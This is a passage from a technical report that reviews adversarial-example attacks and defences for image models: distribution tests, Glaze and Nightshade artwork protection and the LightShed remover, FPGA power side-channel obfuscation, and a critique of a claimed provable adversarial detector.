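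The test needed 1,000 examples to detect the attack, up from 30–50, so a small difference between the two distributions remained. The number of examples such a test needs grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{MMD}^2$, which suggests that the attack cut $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, the squared distance between the distributions, by a factor of about 20 to 33. However, about 970 of the 1,000 images would have fooled the classifier by the time the test detected the attack.

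A real defender would usually need more examples, because these tests assume that a set contains only attacks or only natural images. If a share $f$ of the inputs are attacks, the MMD is multiplied by $f$, and the required number of inputs grows by a factor of $1/f^2$. With one attack in ten inputs, a test that needed 1,000 examples would need about 100,000 inputs, including 10,000 attacks. The defender would then know that the traffic contained attacks, but not which images they were.

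The attack also worked on detectors that examine one image at a time. Kaya and colleagues reduced the performance of five published detectors of both kinds to near chance. Three of the five had passed adaptive tests run by their own developers.

### Protected artworks

Artists add small perturbations to their work to protect it from AI companies, which reverses the usual roles. The person who adds the perturbation is protecting a picture, and the opponent trains a network to detect and remove it. In this report's terms, the protection tool is the generator and the opponent's network is the learned defence. The two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade, have over 8.8 million downloads combined, according to the LightShed project page.

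*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how Glaze and Nightshade work. Glaze chooses an artistic style that differs moderately from the artist's own, then alters the picture so that a network's internal description of it moves towards that style while people see almost no difference. An image generator trained on such pictures learns the wrong style. Nightshade does something similar with subjects, so that a picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people but the network's description of it resembles that of a cat. The original paper, *Nightshade* (2023), reports that 50 such pictures corrupted what an image generator had learned about a subject with a success rate of 70–80%, and that 200 raised the rate above 84%.

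Anyone can download these tools, so an opponent can make as many matched pairs of clean and protected pictures as they like. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the tools' output to train a remover. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs something from the compressed form. Here it learns to discard the picture and reconstruct only the perturbation $\hat\delta$. LightShed measures the entropy of $\hat\delta$, which is zero if the reconstruction is blank, and flags the picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold. It then subtracts:

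$$x_{\text{clean}}=\tilde x-\hat\delta .$$

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and flagged none of the unprotected ones. Like the main results for the remover of Akhtar and colleagues, these results are on unseen variants. Foerster and colleagues also say that LightShed generalises across techniques, so one model can recognise pictures protected by several tools. Covering several known tools would not by itself show that it protects against an unseen generator.

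Martin and colleagues examined what LightShed responds to, using four versions of each of nine pictures in different styles: unprotected, protected by Glaze, protected by Nightshade, and protected by Nightshade and then Glaze. Inside LightShed, the versions of each picture stayed close together, but the unprotected and Nightshade versions formed separate subgroups. The versions with both protections grouped with those from Glaze, the tool applied last. A few channels in the second and third layers responded most strongly, and these were the same across pictures and styles. Using both tools made the perturbation easier to detect.

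This is good evidence that LightShed relies on a few recurring features of the tools' output, although nine pictures are a small sample. The evidence does not show that every effective protection must have those features, because LightShed learned them from existing tools.

Martin and colleagues also conclude that the perturbations follow the content of each picture. Their frequency analysis supports this, since both tools shifted energy along directions already prominent in the picture. Their spatial test is much weaker evidence. They blacken one window of the clean picture, measure the average difference between the result and the whole protected picture, and repeat this for other windows. The two pictures are almost identical outside the window, so the score mostly measures how bright the covered area was. The resulting map would follow the picture's content even if the perturbation were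 random noise.

Other removers need no examples of protected pictures. Some add noise and then restore the detail with a generative model. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to such methods with version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. *GLEAN* trained a new remover on that version and reports promising results, so changing the generator protected pictures only until somebody retrained a remover. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models now threaten these protections without a purpose-built remover.

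### Fixed and fresh perturbations

Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, tested a simpler protection than the artist's tools. It changes every image by the same rule instead of computing a new perturbation for each one. An FPGA is a reprogrammable chip, and two customers sharing one could in principle spy on each other through its power consumption, though current cloud services give each chip to one customer at a time. The power consumption reveals roughly how many of the eight binary digits in each pixel value are ones. With a network trained on such counts, the spy can sometimes tell what the image shows.

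The protection uses a fixed table to replace each of the 256 possible pixel values with another. The new value must be within 30, 60 or 90 of the original, depending on the limit chosen, and its binary form must contain a different number of ones. With a limit of 30, for example, black changes from 0 to 16, so the number of ones rises from zero to one.

Some of the spy's original networks then failed on selected test images. But when the spy retrained on images altered with the same table, accuracy recovered at the largest limit for every type of network tested. On the full ImageNet validation set, the protection also reduced the accuracy of the owner's classifier far more than the spy's.

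The table's design probably explains much of this. Among the allowed replacements, it picks the value $j$ for the original value $i$ that maximises

$$\frac{|j-i|}{|\mathrm{ones}(j)-\mathrm{ones}(i)|}.$$

This favours a large change in brightness and a small change in what the spy measures, but the owner needs the opposite. In practice, the count always changes by one, while brightness changes by almost the full limit. The experiment therefore shows that retraining can defeat a weak fixed perturbation, but it is weaker evidence of how well a better table would work.

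Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust protection will need random changes or changes that depend on the image. This recommendation for future designs is only partly convincing, because a spy who cannot memorise a table that changes every time can still average the noise away. If each count randomly goes up or down by one, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in a single measurement, but only 0.1 in the average of 100 measurements of the same image. Fresh noise therefore protects best when the spy sees each image only once. Repeated measurements do not help against a fixed table, because it gives the same result each time.

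### A claim of provable detection

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) combine a secret with a mathematical argument in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. They call their work the first rigorous theory of when detection must succeed, although the certified detectors in the previous section already had guarantees of a different kind.

Their detector compares a classifier's activations for an image with a rounded copy of the image. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether its value is rounded down or up to the next prime number. At two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes either 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images, once using the activations and once using the rounded pixels. An attack should move the activations towards the wrong class but leave the neighbours found from the rounded pixels much the same. The detector measures this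 mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances within one group of points with the pattern within another.

For a perturbed image, the central theorem gives a lower bound on this mismatch that holds with high probability:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2\;\ge\;2\theta(1-\theta)\,\big(\gamma-D\big)_+^2 .$$

Here the neighbours in the first description split into an inner group and an outer group. $\theta$ is the share in the outer group, and $\gamma$ is the gap between the two groups' distances from the image. $D$ is the greatest distance between any two neighbours in the second description. The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero, so the bound is uninformative unless $\gamma$ is larger than $D$.

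A second theorem derives a margin $\tau\ge0$ between this bound and one for clean images. If $\tau$ is positive and the detector estimates the mismatch accurately enough, a simple threshold separates adversarial images from clean ones. The theorems do not prove that every successful attack produces a positive margin. The guaranteed part of $\tau$ grows with the square of the perturbation's size and must exceed another term that depends on how spread out the clean neighbours are, so the guarantee is weakest for the smallest perturbations. The proofs also assume that the classifier's activations respond to small changes in a regular way. The result therefore does not conflict with Tramèr's reduction, which concerns detectors that stop every attack within a given distance.

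The tested detector also differs from the one in the theorems. The proofs cover only nearest neighbours, but the tested version also compares each image with the centres of clusters in the training data and passes six measurements to a trained classifier.

| Measurements used | Detection accuracy on four attacks |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours only | 62.5–76.2% |
| Cluster centres only | 65.0–83.5% |
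| Both | 97.0–98.0% |

If the proven margin were usually positive and large enough to estimate, the first row should be close to 100%. The theorems do not explain the full detector's high accuracy, which is an experimental result.

Kaul and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks designed to reduce the mismatch, and detection accuracy fell to 84–90%. The attacker knew the design but not the secret bits, and optimised against a guess about how the bits were distributed. This corresponds to partial knowledge in Carlini and Wagner's scheme.

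Keeping the bits secret may protect the detector less than it seems to. At four decimal places, the precision in several of the paper's examples, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so rounding moves a pixel value by less than 0.0036. One step on the usual 0–255 scale is 0.0039, so an attacker who knows none of the bits can predict the rounded image to within one brightness step. If the detector used that precision, its resistance probably came from an objective that was hard to optimise, as in the first attack on the dropout detector. An attack by outside researchers who know the bits would be a better test.

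### Regularities from the generator and from the closeness limit

If an attacker can remove a regularity without making the perturbation much larger, the regularity must have come from the generator or the data, because removing one that follows from the closeness limit should be impossible or require a larger perturbation.

| Regularity | What happened when an attacker tried to remove it | Likely source |
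|---|---|---|
| Changed border pixels in MNIST digits | Attacks worked without it | Generator and dataset |
| Unusual activations inside the classifier | Nearly disappeared, with 97% of attacks still successful | Mostly the generator |
| Recurring features in Glaze and Nightshade | Glaze 2.1 changed the tool, and *GLEAN* retrained on it | Probably the generator |
| Predictions that vary under dropout | Perturbations had to be about five times longer on CIFAR-10 | Partly closeness |
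| A natural image lies nearby | Cannot be removed | Closeness |

The dropout result fits the previous section's argument about small margins, since switching off a few neurons can change the label of an image so close to the decision boundary. To get a stable wrong label, the attacker has to perturb the image more. Carlini and Wagner's larger perturbations were still imperceptible on CIFAR-10, so the need for larger perturbations didn't stop their attack, but a strict limit on perturbation size could have ruled some of them out.

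The last regularity can help a remover, which only has to find a natural image close to the one it receives. It cannot identify an attack, because a clean image also has a natural image nearby, namely itself. It helps a remover most when the person who added the perturbation cannot respond. Someone attacking a classifier can compute a new perturbation against the remover and the classifier together, as Borkar and colleagues did. But an artist who adds a perturbation to a picture cannot change the copies that others have already downloaded, so a remover built years later can still be used on them.
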